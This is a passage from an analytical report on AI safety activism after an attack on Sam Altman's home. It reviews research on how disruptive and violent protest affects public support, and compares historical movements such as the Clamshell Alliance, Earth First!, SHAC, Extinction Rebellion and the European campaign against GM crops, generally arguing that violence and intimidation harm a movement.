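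If the groups do divert some people from violence, those cases are unlikely to be reported. A student who considered arson, went to a PauseAI meeting and wrote to his MP instead would not make the news. The groups could collect some evidence, though from a small and biased sample, by keeping confidential records of whom they warned or banned and what happened to those people afterwards. Researchers could then compare those who stayed with those who left.

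The groups are known to have changed little since April. PauseAI published its appeal for respectful dialogue and promised to "continue" moderating its forums, and Stop AI promised nonviolence. The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack the day it happened. Elmore was on her way to a demonstration on Capitol Hill when the questions started. She felt that people were smearing her group, and expected the public to learn to tell peaceful activists from violent individuals.

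Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, did not think it was fair to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

Stop AI's exchange with Moreno-Gama shows what that effort might involve. The group was right to ban discussion of violence on its forum, but the ban also ended the only conversation in which he is known to have raised the subject with a group of activists. His question about the rules was not a threat, and police could have done little with a report of it. But a moderator could have given him the same answer and then asked him privately why he wanted to know.

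## What research finds about disruptive and violent protest

Most of the arguments about tactics depend on guesses about how people will react. Stop AI expects its blockades to win over more people than they put off, PauseAI expects the opposite, and opponents of violence predict a backlash that would ruin the chance of a treaty. Social scientists have tested similar predictions about other movements, especially the climate movement. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure different things. A protest can change how people feel about the protesters, about moderate groups in the same movement, and about the goal, as well as what governments or companies do. It may improve one of these and worsen another.

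### Liking for the protesters

Research most consistently finds that people dislike disruptive protesters. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. The causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. Participants supported a movement less when it used extreme actions such as blocking highways or vandalising property. They thought the actions immoral and felt less connection to the activists, so they identified less with the movement. The "dilemma" is that the same actions are good at attracting attention and pressuring institutions.

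Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, measured how much support activists lose by blocking a street. In June 2023 they gave 1,698 people in Germany one of three versions of an invented newspaper report about a climate protest in Berlin. The activists either demonstrated in a park beside the transport ministry, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street and were attacked by a driver. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for their actions was 8.0 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. The sample leaned left and was two-thirds male, but the drop was similar among the groups it under-represented. The attack did not increase readers' support for the activists' actions, although activists sometimes hope that the public will side with them if someone attacks them.

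Real protests produce the same dislike. Social Change Lab, a British research group, surveyed the public in April 2022 after the climate group Just Stop Oil had blockaded oil depots, and found that 18% supported the protests and 56% opposed them. Social Change Lab has ties to disruptive protest. Its founder, James Ozden, used to work with Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. But it does publish results that are unfavorable to activists.

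Hunger strikes may do a movement less harm. Joly and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people viewed rebel groups more favorably after reading that they used demonstrations or hunger strikes, while sit-ins and blockades made no significant difference. This is only mildly encouraging for Callender, because a rebel group fasting against a government is very different from a man fasting outside Anthropic.

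### Support for moderate groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" after studying donations to seven major US civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations when radical ones were active. But civil rights was in the news for many reasons in those years, so the radicals may not have caused the increase.

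Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Support for a moderate group rose when people also learned about a radical group in the same movement. The radical group's tactics caused the increase, while a radical agenda had no effect. This result is compatible with that of *The activist's dilemma*, which Willer and Feinberg also worked on, because a blockade can make its organisers less popular and their moderate allies more popular.

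Social Change Lab then looked for the effect outside the laboratory. From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again just after. The share who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (*p* = 0.007). *Nature Sustainability* later published the study as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

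The effect was small. Average support for Friends of the Earth rose from 4.35 to 4.41 on the survey's scale, and people were no more willing to donate to the group or sign its petitions. The study also had no control group, and coverage of the UN's COP27 climate summit, which took place at the same time, might have raised support for any environmental group. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which the summit should also have raised.

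A commenter on the study doubted that 92% of adults had heard of Just Stop Oil. Ozden agreed that the figure was too high, and said that around 60% had also claimed to know an organisation that did not exist. Some respondents may therefore have tended to say yes whatever the question. That would not easily explain the results, though, because those respondents should have said yes to climate policies too. A bigger problem is that the survey described both groups to respondents, one after the other, which made the contrast between them clearer than it is in daily life.

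Other researchers have tested for the effect and not found it. Joly and colleagues found that blockades did not change feelings about Fridays for Future, the school climate strike movement. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* also reports no gain for a moderate group. The positive results are not fully independent, since Brent Simpson worked on both the online experiments and the published M25 study. The effect probably exists in some conditions, but a movement should not count on it.

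Moderates can also be blamed for things they did not do. In the German experiment, 23% of the people who read about the demonstration in the park later said that the activists had blocked a street. They presumably expected this because climate activists were known for blockades.

### Support for the goal

Here the studies disagree most. Three more of them are worth adding.

*The Activist's Dilemma* covers several causes, but Jarren Nylund and his colleagues wanted to know whether climate is different. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments in which people read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* showed each participant one of 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests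 in Britain. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* tested reactions to protests such as blockading a KFC drive-through among people who already cared more than average about animals.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Support for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 in six experiments | Extreme and milder protests for various causes | Lower in five of the six |
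| Joly and colleagues | 1,698 | Street blockade and park demonstration | No significant difference |
| Social Change Lab, April 2022 | About 2,000 in each of three surveys | Before, during and after oil protests | No significant change |
| Social Change Lab, November 2022 | 1,415 | Same people before and after the M25 protests | Rose, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to a larger rise |
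| Nylund, in Anthropocene | 511 in the main experiment | Blockade with spray paint and peaceful rally | Climate concern and intention to act higher |
| Vandeweerdt | 2,573 readers and 649 others | News of a disruptive protest and no news | Policy support up by 3 points, from 47% |
| Social Change Lab, animal rights | 4,757 | Different protests and messages | Lower in the short term |

Part of the disagreement comes from the comparisons. Vandeweerdt's study suggests that news of a blockade does more for environmental policy than silence, but not that it does more than news of a march. Readers were also 13 points more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems, which is not surprising just after they had read about it, and 5 points less likely to call themselves environmentalists. (The post gives these changes as percentages, and they seem to be percentage points.)

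Most of the remaining variation in results comes from the cause. Blockades do little harm to support for climate action, perhaps because most people made up their minds about it years ago. Animal rights has fewer supporters, and disruptive protest reduces support for the goal as well as for the activists, though other work by Social Change Lab suggests that the damage fades. But *Extreme Protest Tactics* found that occupations, blockades and damage to infrastructure reduced support for climate policies too, and that more extreme actions reduced it more.

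An average can also hide opposite changes in opinion among different groups. After the M25 protests, people who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become more supportive of climate policies as they heard more about Just Stop Oil, while people who did not tended to become less supportive. The pattern was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14).

In his critique, *Feinberg et al., 2020*, Ozden argues that experiments like Feinberg's are unfair to disruptive protest because they show every participant a protest, while in reality a march may get no coverage and a blockade may lead the news. This is a good point about attention, but wider coverage increases support for the goal only if seeing a blockade makes viewers at least a little more sympathetic. If it makes them less sympathetic, a larger audience reduces support further.

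Asking people directly is also inconclusive. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of Americans said disruptive protests lowered their support for efforts against climate change, and 13% said the protests raised it. Yet reminding some respondents of the protests did not shift their beliefs about climate change. People's answers seem to reflect how annoyed they are rather than whether they have changed their minds.

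Publication bias makes these findings harder to judge. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find clear effects, so some experiments that found no effect have probably never appeared. Several of these researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes a disappointing result harder to hide but doesn't require them to publish it.

### Policy change

There is much less evidence on whether protest produces the laws or treaties campaigners want, partly because researchers can't randomly assign blockades to parliaments. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a 2009 study by Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule finding that environmental protests increased the attention legislators gave to the environment. Attention is only the first step towards a law, and the Fund has an interest in showing that the protests it pays for work.

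Social Change Lab also surveyed 120 academics who study politics and social movements, and 69% considered the strategic use of nonviolent disruption important to a movement's success, a higher share than for any other tactical factor listed. The same share thought it could be effective for an issue with high awareness and public support, such as climate change. By contrast, 78% of Britons in a YouGov poll said that disruptive protest hinders a cause.

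The academics were much less sure that disruption helps causes with low awareness and little support: 48% thought it at least somewhat effective for these causes, and 42% at least somewhat ineffective. Even on climate, 45% agreed that disruptive protests cause a backlash. Disruption could be effective and still cause a backlash if some protests work and others do damage. The academics generally preferred protests aimed directly at the institutions causing the harm.

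The survey's way of finding experts was a weakness. Social Change Lab listed about 100 academics, mostly people whose papers it thought were good. Just over half replied, and it asked them to pass the questions on to colleagues. People who study protest for a living may also be inclined to think that protest matters. Still, they know the evidence better than the public does, which makes their doubts about unpopular causes more believable.

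### Violent campaigns and riots

The best-known evidence against violence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to the larger number of people who take part in nonviolent campaigns. Far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, and when a movement includes the relatives and neighbours of soldiers and officials, some of those soldiers and officials stop obeying orders.

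Critics have attacked how the data set sorts campaigns. A campaign can count as nonviolent if it was mostly so, even if some of its supporters rioted. If it wins, the data set records a nonviolent success, although the riots may have helped. *Violence, What is It Good for?* (Onursal, Hobbs and Wright, 2023) argues that repeated waves of riots can wear down a government until it gives in. PeaceWorker's *People Are in the Streets Protesting Donald Trump* argues instead that movements with a violent fringe usually win in spite of it. Both views could be right, but about different countries.

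Selection bias is a more serious problem. People often take up arms after peaceful methods have failed, or because the government shoots peaceful marchers. Violent campaigns may therefore fail more often because they start from a worse position. The data set also leaves out campaigns with fewer than 1,000 participants, a threshold PauseAI's largest rally would barely meet, so it misses many campaigns that failed to grow.

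A dictator falls when enough people stop obeying him, but OpenAI doesn't need the public's obedience to train a model. It does need its researchers, so the nearest equivalent to soldiers changing sides would be lab employees refusing to work. Chenoweth and Stephan's reasoning suggests that violence would make this less likely, since few employees would join a movement that had threatened them. But we can't infer from their 53% success rate how likely a campaign for regulation is to succeed, let alone one that has to succeed in both Washington and Beijing.

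Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compared how counties near Black-led protests in the United States voted between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 1.6 to 2.5%, and they were especially effective when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. After such attacks, newspapers wrote about civil rights, but when protesters started the violence, the coverage turned to crime and disorder.

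Places that had riots might have voted differently anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots themselves. After the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, riots were less likely where it rained. Rain in April should not have affected the November election in any other way, so comparing wet and dry places is something like an experiment. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide a very close election. He said that nonviolent protest had achieved many of the same results without splitting the Democratic coalition (quoted in Princeton University's *How Violent Protests Change Politics*, 2020).

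That range is wide, and the method fails if the rain also affected the vote in some other way. The effect on policy can also differ from the effect on votes. Congress passed the Fair Housing Act within a week of King's murder, during the riots, although the Senate had approved a version in March.

Neither study covers an attack by a lone man with a firebomb. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people read about activists who used bombs, committed acts of terrorism or smashed windows. Participants consistently supported violent activists less than nonviolent ones, according to the review by Joly and colleagues. So there is good evidence that attacks on AI companies would make the movement less popular. It is plausible that they would also prevent a treaty, but nobody has tested anything like that claim.

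### Research on AI campaigns

No published experiment or poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how people react to protest about AI. In its funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab said there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people about AI governance. A few studies have since tested messages, which is useful but doesn't show how people react to protest.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and extinction had the least in every demographic group. In March 2026, Social Change Lab got a similar result from a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, described in the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction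 14. The trial also measured some action, and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The issues that worry people do not always move them to act. Transformer reported that other research by Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The effect of a warning may also depend on who gives it. Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic helped bring PauseAI UK a surge of supporters, which would have been hard to predict from a survey that tested a written message.

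### How far the findings apply to AI

Disruptive protest almost certainly makes people dislike AI protesters too, since research has found this effect for causes on both the left and the right. Blocking doors is therefore a poor choice if Stop AI's members want to be liked, but they could accept being disliked if the blockades helped other groups or furthered the cause.

Disruptive protests over AI seem unlikely to help other groups in the movement at present. A radical flank effect requires people to notice two groups and tell them apart. Just Stop Oil was in the news every day during the M25 protests, and Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades. Most people have probably never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI. Their names are similar, and journalists often lump them together. Someone who sees a blockade on the news could easily blame PauseAI for it, as some of the German readers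 blamed demonstrators in a park for blocking a street. An MP or a technology reporter who knows both groups might see the contrast and prefer PauseAI, but nobody has tested this on politicians or lab employees.

If Simpson and his colleagues are right that only radical tactics, and not radical demands, make moderates look better, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on AGI would not by itself make a treaty to pause its development sound reasonable.

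The effect on the goal is harder to predict. As with climate change, large majorities tell pollsters that they want action, in this case regulation of AI. But as with animal rights, people have thought about the issue much less than about climate change, so their views may be easier to shift in either direction. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that AI is not yet a strongly polarising issue there. Ozden thinks that radical protest on an unfamiliar issue mostly makes people form an opinion for the first time. This could help the movement, or badly harm it if people first hear about superintelligence through news of its opponents padlocking doors. One animal advocate commenting on the M25 study thought that a minority of activists had "poisoned" the word "vegan" in the United States.

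By the academics' standards, Stop AI chooses sensible targets when it blocks an AI company rather than a road. Social Change Lab similarly suspects that Just Stop Oil did better in April 2022 because blocking oil depots inconvenienced fewer ordinary people than blocking the M25. But Nylund's participants judged activists no more kindly for targeting a fossil fuel company than for targeting a shopping centre. The effective altruism conference was a poor target on either view.

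These effects also depend on people hearing about the protest. Hardly anyone saw Stop AI's blockades, so they have probably changed public opinion very little. The attack on Sam Altman's home got far more attention. If the public knows about a radical wing of the AI risk movement at all, it probably learned of it through an act of violence, and violent protest is the kind with the most consistent evidence of harm to a movement's public support.

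The academics most often blamed infighting for the failure of movements. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the climate movement benefits from its mix of tactics because its members agree on an overall goal. The AI safety movement lacks that agreement. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) found it small and divided between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. Even those who worry about extinction disagree over whether to ask for a pause, a treaty or a permanent ban, so people blockading a lab and people marching outside it may be asking for different things.

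## How other movements handled the same dispute

Movements can break up over tactics even when their members share a goal. Everyone in the Clamshell Alliance wanted to stop a single nuclear power plant, at Seabrook in New Hampshire. Within about three years the group had split over whether it was acceptable for members to cut a fence, and two years later it no longer existed. Radical environmentalists, animal rights campaigners and climate protesters have had similar disputes.

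### The fence at Seabrook

The fullest account is *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey, 1986), by an anthropologist who attended the Alliance's congresses in the late 1970s and later interviewed former members. It describes two successes that inspired the Alliance's founders. In Massachusetts, an activist toppled a weather tower at the site of a planned nuclear plant, turned himself in and made his trial a debate about nuclear power. The court acquitted him on a technicality, a better result than Stop AI got from Wynd Kaufmyn's trial. In Wyhl, West Germany, 28,000 people forced their way onto a building site, and protesters held it for more than a year until the authorities cancelled the plant.

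In April 1977 the Alliance tried the same thing at Seabrook. Police arrested 1,414 members, who refused bail and spent two weeks locked in National Guard armouries, where they made every decision by consensus. The governor released them on good terms, and about three dozen similar groups formed around the country within a year.

The trouble began in 1978, when more than 5,000 people had trained for another occupation and the authorities, who did not want mass arrests, offered the site for a legal three-day rally instead. The Clamshell Alliance's rules let any member block a decision, and consulting all the local groups took at least two months, which was too long to wait before answering. The coordinating committee accepted the offer by itself because it was afraid of losing the support of local landowners. The rally was peaceful and drew 18,000 people by the Alliance's count and over 20,000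 by Downey's. But members accused the committee of elitism, and the Alliance's retrospective says that the organisation never recovered.

The members who were angriest about the rally became known as the "action faction". They wanted to cut through the fence, wear helmets and gas masks, and resist removal instead of sitting down to be arrested. Their opponents wanted strict rules against damaging property. One Boston organiser had said that cutting a fence was "an act of violence". *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?*, published in the anarchist paper Fifth Estate, treated this as absurd because the group was planning to occupy somebody else's land.

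The Alliance tried to fix the problem by changing how it made decisions. In March 1979, after an earlier congress had rejected all 55 proposals put to it, more than 150 members met for a weekend and agreed that a 90% majority could decide when consensus failed. By June they were deadlocked again, because neither side in the argument over the fence had close to 90%. A new voting rule was unlikely to help much when the losing side cared more about the fence than about keeping the Alliance together.

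The action faction left to form the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which needed only a 75% majority to make decisions. In October 1979 about 3,000 of its supporters faced 400 police officers with water cannon, tear gas and clubs, and failed to get in. The dispute continued in the new group: *A Weekend at Seabrook* (1979), an eyewitness report in The Harvard Crimson, describes a five-hour meeting that evening at which some people wanted to keep cutting fences and others feared real violence. A second attempt in May 1980 also failed, and both organisations had collapsed by the end of 1981. The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics* reports that many members had thought the rift was temporary.

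Scholars disagree about the cause. The sociologist Steven Barkan argued in 1979 that the Alliance was too small to disrupt construction by itself, so it had to court the public, and did so at the expense of its members' solidarity. Downey replies that the group was weak partly by choice. Its members saw themselves as equal citizens resisting domination, which ruled out most ways of deciding quickly or applying force. Barkan's explanation fits Stop AI better, since a group that can disrupt a lab only briefly has little choice but to care what the public thinks.

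The anti-nuclear cause did better than the group. One reactor at Seabrook opened in 1990, but the owners abandoned the second, and the main utility went bankrupt in 1988. The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017) credits the 1977 occupation with helping to start a national backlash that curbed plans for hundreds of reactors. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and rising construction costs probably mattered more. New Hampshire voted out its pro-nuclear governor in 1978, largely because his challenger opposed the higher electricity rates that would pay for the plant, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*.

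### Earth First! and the Earth Liberation Front

Dave Foreman and a few friends founded Earth First! in 1980 because they thought the big American conservation groups compromised too much. Some supporters practised "monkeywrenching", which meant sabotaging logging and road-building machinery, or driving metal spikes into trees so that sawmills would not want them. Earth First! had no formal membership and no agreed rule about these tactics.

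In 1987 a saw blade hit a spike at a mill in Cloverdale, California, and broke, badly injuring a worker. Nobody proved that Earth First! was involved. Judi Bari, an organiser who hoped to win over timber workers, persuaded Earth First! groups in northern California to renounce tree spiking in 1990, before a summer of mass blockades. Foreman, who put wilderness before labour politics, left the movement the same year.

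Weeks after the renunciation, a bomb exploded in Bari's car and nearly killed her. Police arrested her and her passenger on suspicion of transporting the bomb. Prosecutors never charged them, and in 2002 a jury awarded $4.4 million for violations of their civil rights. The police were badly at fault, but Earth First!'s association with sabotage presumably made the accusation easier to believe.

Activists from Earth First!'s British branch tried a different solution in 1992. They wanted Earth First! to stick to open civil disobedience, so they launched the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) as a separate name for people who preferred sabotage. Anyone could act in the ELF's name by following its guidelines, which told people to cause economic damage and to take precautions against harming any animal, human or otherwise. This structure left nobody able to call off a bad plan, but the sociologist Paul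 Joosse argued in 2007 that it also let the ELF avoid quarrels over ideology, because people with irreconcilable views could act in its name without having to meet.

In 1998 Earth Liberation Front arsonists caused about $12 million of damage at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, which rebuilt and went ahead with its expansion. In 2001 members of the group burned a research centre at the University of Washington because they thought a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees, although his work was mostly conventional crossbreeding. Federal investigators broke up the main American cell with the help of an informant. In 2007 a judge sentenced ten of its members to between 3 and 13 years in prison, and treated some of the arsons as terrorism.

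The fires killed nobody. In 1998 Bron Taylor, a scholar of religion, examined accusations of terrorism against radical environmentalists and found little evidence that they had tried to kill or maim, despite their warlike language and their belief that ecological collapse was coming. He thought their reverence for life helped restrain them. His finding is mildly reassuring about people who warn of extinction from AI, whose cause is saving human lives. But he studied a movement's members, and a lone attacker may never have absorbed its restraints.

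Logging of ancient forests on federal land in the Pacific Northwest fell steeply in the early 1990s, mainly because of a series of lawsuits over the northern spotted owl, although the blockades had helped make the forests a national issue.

### Campaigns against company staff

The animal rights case is uncomfortable because intimidation very nearly worked. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) set out in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. SHAC demonstrated at the company's laboratories, targeted the banks, insurers, investors and suppliers it depended on, and published details about the people who worked for them. Many supporters did no more than shout outside offices. Others sent hoax bombs, vandalised cars and told their targets' neighbours that the targets were paedophiles. In 2001 three men beat Huntingdon's managing director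 with clubs outside his home.

SHAC's official position was that it campaigned within the law and was not responsible for what anonymous sympathisers did. This arrangement worked for a few years. Huntingdon's bank dropped it, and the Bank of England had to give it an account because no commercial bank would. Its insurer left too, so the government insured it. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of its parent company on the morning trading was due to start.

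Rune Ellefsen, a criminologist who has studied the campaign, describes a contest in which each side kept adapting to the other. Britain passed a law in 2005 against using crimes or threats to break up an animal research company's business relationships. The United States passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006. That same year, an American court sent six SHAC activists to prison for one to six years, largely over a website that published targets' addresses and praise for attacks on them. In 2009 a British court jailed seven people, including SHAC's founders, for four to 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail, after the jury did not accept that the organisers were separate from the intimidators.

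Huntingdon survived, and SHAC closed in 2014. The number of animal experiments in Britain rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to more than 4 million in 2013, mostly because laboratories were breeding more genetically modified mice. Even if Huntingdon had shut down, its customers could have taken their tests elsewhere.

British courts have since also become harsher about property damage. In June 2026 a judge jailed four members of Palestine Action for several years over a raid on a factory owned by the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems. They had caused £1.2 million of damage, and a police officer suffered a broken back. The judge found a "terrorist connection" because the raiders meant to stop the company operating or to force the government to do so (Melley 2026, *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory*). Days later the appeal court upheld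 a ban on the group as a terrorist organisation (Hartog 2026, *UK appeals court upholds ban on Palestine Action as a terrorist organization*). On the judge's reasoning, somebody who smashed servers in Britain to stop a lab from training a model could be sentenced as a terrorist.

### Two retreats from disruption

Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, was committed to nonviolence from the start and asked large numbers of people to get arrested. Farrer, Doyle and Smith (2023) consider it an important new development in environmental direct action. It based its strategy partly on Erica Chenoweth's finding that hardly any campaign had failed once 3.5% of the population took part. Matthews (2020) objects that the figure comes from a different kind of campaign and that Extinction Rebellion misused the research. Stop AI generalizes in a similar way on its website, where it says that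 history shows nonviolent movements can win quickly if enough people cooperate.

Nonviolence was settled within Extinction Rebellion, so its members argued about whom to inconvenience. In 2019 the group dropped a plan to close Heathrow airport with drones and announced that anyone who went ahead would be acting independently, according to Airside International's *Heathrow disruption called off by Extinction Rebellion*. An offshoot called Heathrow Pause went ahead. Police arrested several of its members beforehand, DW reported, and flights continued.

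In October 2019, a small group within Extinction Rebellion decided to climb onto London trains during the morning rush hour. Extinction Rebellion's *Today's tube action* (2019) says that members had met the plan with "overwhelming opposition" two days earlier. But any small group could act in the organisation's name if it followed a list of principles, so nobody had the power to forbid the action. At Canning Town, furious passengers pulled two protesters off the roof of a train. Trains were an odd target for a climate group, and pictures of the incident spread widely.

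At the start of 2023 Extinction Rebellion gave up public disruption as its main tactic, at least for a while. Its statement *WE QUIT* promised to put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks", and invited 100,000 people to gather at Parliament that April. Organisers claimed that tens of thousands came, and the government made no concessions. Just Stop Oil, a smaller and more disruptive group, mocked the retreat and promised to carry on, as Inside Climate News' *‘We Quit’* (2023) reported. The Conversation's *Extinction Rebellion says ‘we quit’*, by a historian and activist, called the decision unsurprising because such movements rarely last more than a few years, even when the problem they address persists.

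Just Stop Oil had a narrower demand, that the government issue no new licences for oil and gas. Courts punished its members heavily for pursuing it. In 2024 a judge jailed five people for planning the M25 protests that YouGov's surveys had covered, and gave one of them five years, later reduced to four. *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists* (Montague, 2026) cites a count of 286 cases since 2019 in which Britain imprisoned climate or Palestine protesters. A campaign group co-published the count, but there is little doubt that sentences have become longer.

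The Labour government elected in 2024 committed to ending new oil and gas licences. In spring 2025 Just Stop Oil declared victory and said it was "hanging up the hi-vis". Labour's leaders had always condemned the group and had other reasons for the policy, so it is hard to say how much credit the protesters deserve.

The victory did not last. On 2 September 2026 about 60 Just Stop Oil activists blocked the road outside Parliament after the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised the possibility of more drilling in the North Sea (Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months*). In October the government approved the Jackdaw gas field. Rosebank, a large oilfield, was still awaiting approval because campaigners had challenged its permits in court and forced the developers to reapply (MarineLink's *British Government Approval for Rosebank Oilfield Expected by End of Year*, 2026). In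 December the government put off the decision until 2027 (Grenada Chronicle's *Why is the UK delaying a decision on Rosebank oil until 2027?*, 2026). At Rosebank, at least, court challenges have delayed the oil industry for longer than road blockades have.

### What the Luddites did

Both sides of the argument about AI protest often mention the Luddites, and critics use the name as an insult. Mauro Lubrano told Goldman that the Luddites did not oppose technology itself and turned to violence because nobody listened to them.

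Historians mostly agree with him on the first point. The textile workers who smashed machines in the English Midlands and North from 1811 wanted better pay and an end to shoddy work, and they often spared the machines of employers who treated them fairly. Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

On the second point, the order of events fits Lubrano's account better in Yorkshire than in Nottingham. Yorkshire's cloth finishers had spent years asking Parliament to enforce old laws against certain machines, and Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. In Nottingham, the knitters' big campaign for a bill in Parliament came after the machine-breaking had started. The violence won some of them brief pay rises, but it did not get rid of the machines. The government then made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of troops. A group of Luddites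 murdered a mill owner, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

### How Europe turned against genetically modified crops

Protesters have sometimes succeeded against a new technology that rich companies badly wanted to sell. The most detailed attempt to apply one of these cases to AI is *Go Mobilize?*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by charlieh943, who had taken part in AI protests. It draws on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians.

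In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew or cared about genetically modified (GM) crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several European countries banned crops that the EU had approved, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve anything new, which amounted to a moratorium across the EU. By 2018 European farmers were growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

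Disruption played a limited part in this. Activists blocked ships and tore up crop trials, often secretly at night, because they wanted to make the trials too expensive rather than to get on television. Protecting one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Some of that drop must be due to the moratorium, because there was little point in testing crops that nobody could sell. Juries could be sympathetic. In 2000, a Norwich jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace volunteers who had openly destroyed a field of GM maize.

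The essay gives more weight to three other factors. The first was luck, because mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep made people nervous about what scientists and farmers were doing, though neither had any logical connection with GM food. The second was that the protesters had allies in power, since Green parties sat in several governments. The third was that a few determined countries could hold up the rest.

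The sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro add that the industry was vulnerable through supermarkets. A chain that dropped GM ingredients lost almost nothing and looked responsible. By contrast, AI companies sell directly to more than a billion users, most of whom like the product.

The campaigners were probably wrong about the safety of GM food. Most scientific bodies consider approved GM crops as safe to eat as ordinary ones, and charlieh943 finds the worries about AI more credible than those about GM crops. Europe's experience shows that protest can help restrict a technology, whether or not the restriction is a good idea.

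### Which lessons survive the differences

AI campaigners share these movements' sense of urgency and, like them, have a handful of companies to campaign against. The differences between them and these movements matter more for some tactics than for others.

Most of these movements could lose and try again. Anti-nuclear campaigners lost at Seabrook but won elsewhere, and Three Mile Island frightened the public without causing a global catastrophe. People who expect a single irreversible catastrophe can't count on a second chance, but these cases give little support for escalating sooner. Escalation did not speed things up at Seabrook or Vail. It came closest to working against Huntingdon and the GM trials, which were fragile targets because Huntingdon's bank could abandon it and the GM plants grew in open fields. Frontier labs have far more money and much better security. *Go Mobilize?* rejects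 sabotaging the supply of AI chips for a similar reason, since labs do not build their models for short-term profit and would pay more for chips.

The essay then discusses whether sabotage by people inside the labs would be more effective. That idea seems worse than the one it replaces, because it would give every lab a reason to get rid of employees who worry about safety.

The second big difference is that AI protesters often have friends, former colleagues and occasionally flatmates at the labs, while the campaigners against GM crops, as the essay points out, had no friends at Monsanto. In a comment on the forum, charlieh943 suggests that the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then campaigned to control it may be a closer match than Greenpeace. The SHAC approach would therefore do AI campaigners more harm than it did SHAC, because it would frighten the people best placed to refuse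 to work, to testify or to resign in public, as Jacob Coxon did. The essay had suggested in 2023 that a strike by AI safety researchers might set off wider protest, and Coxon's resignation had a little of that effect.

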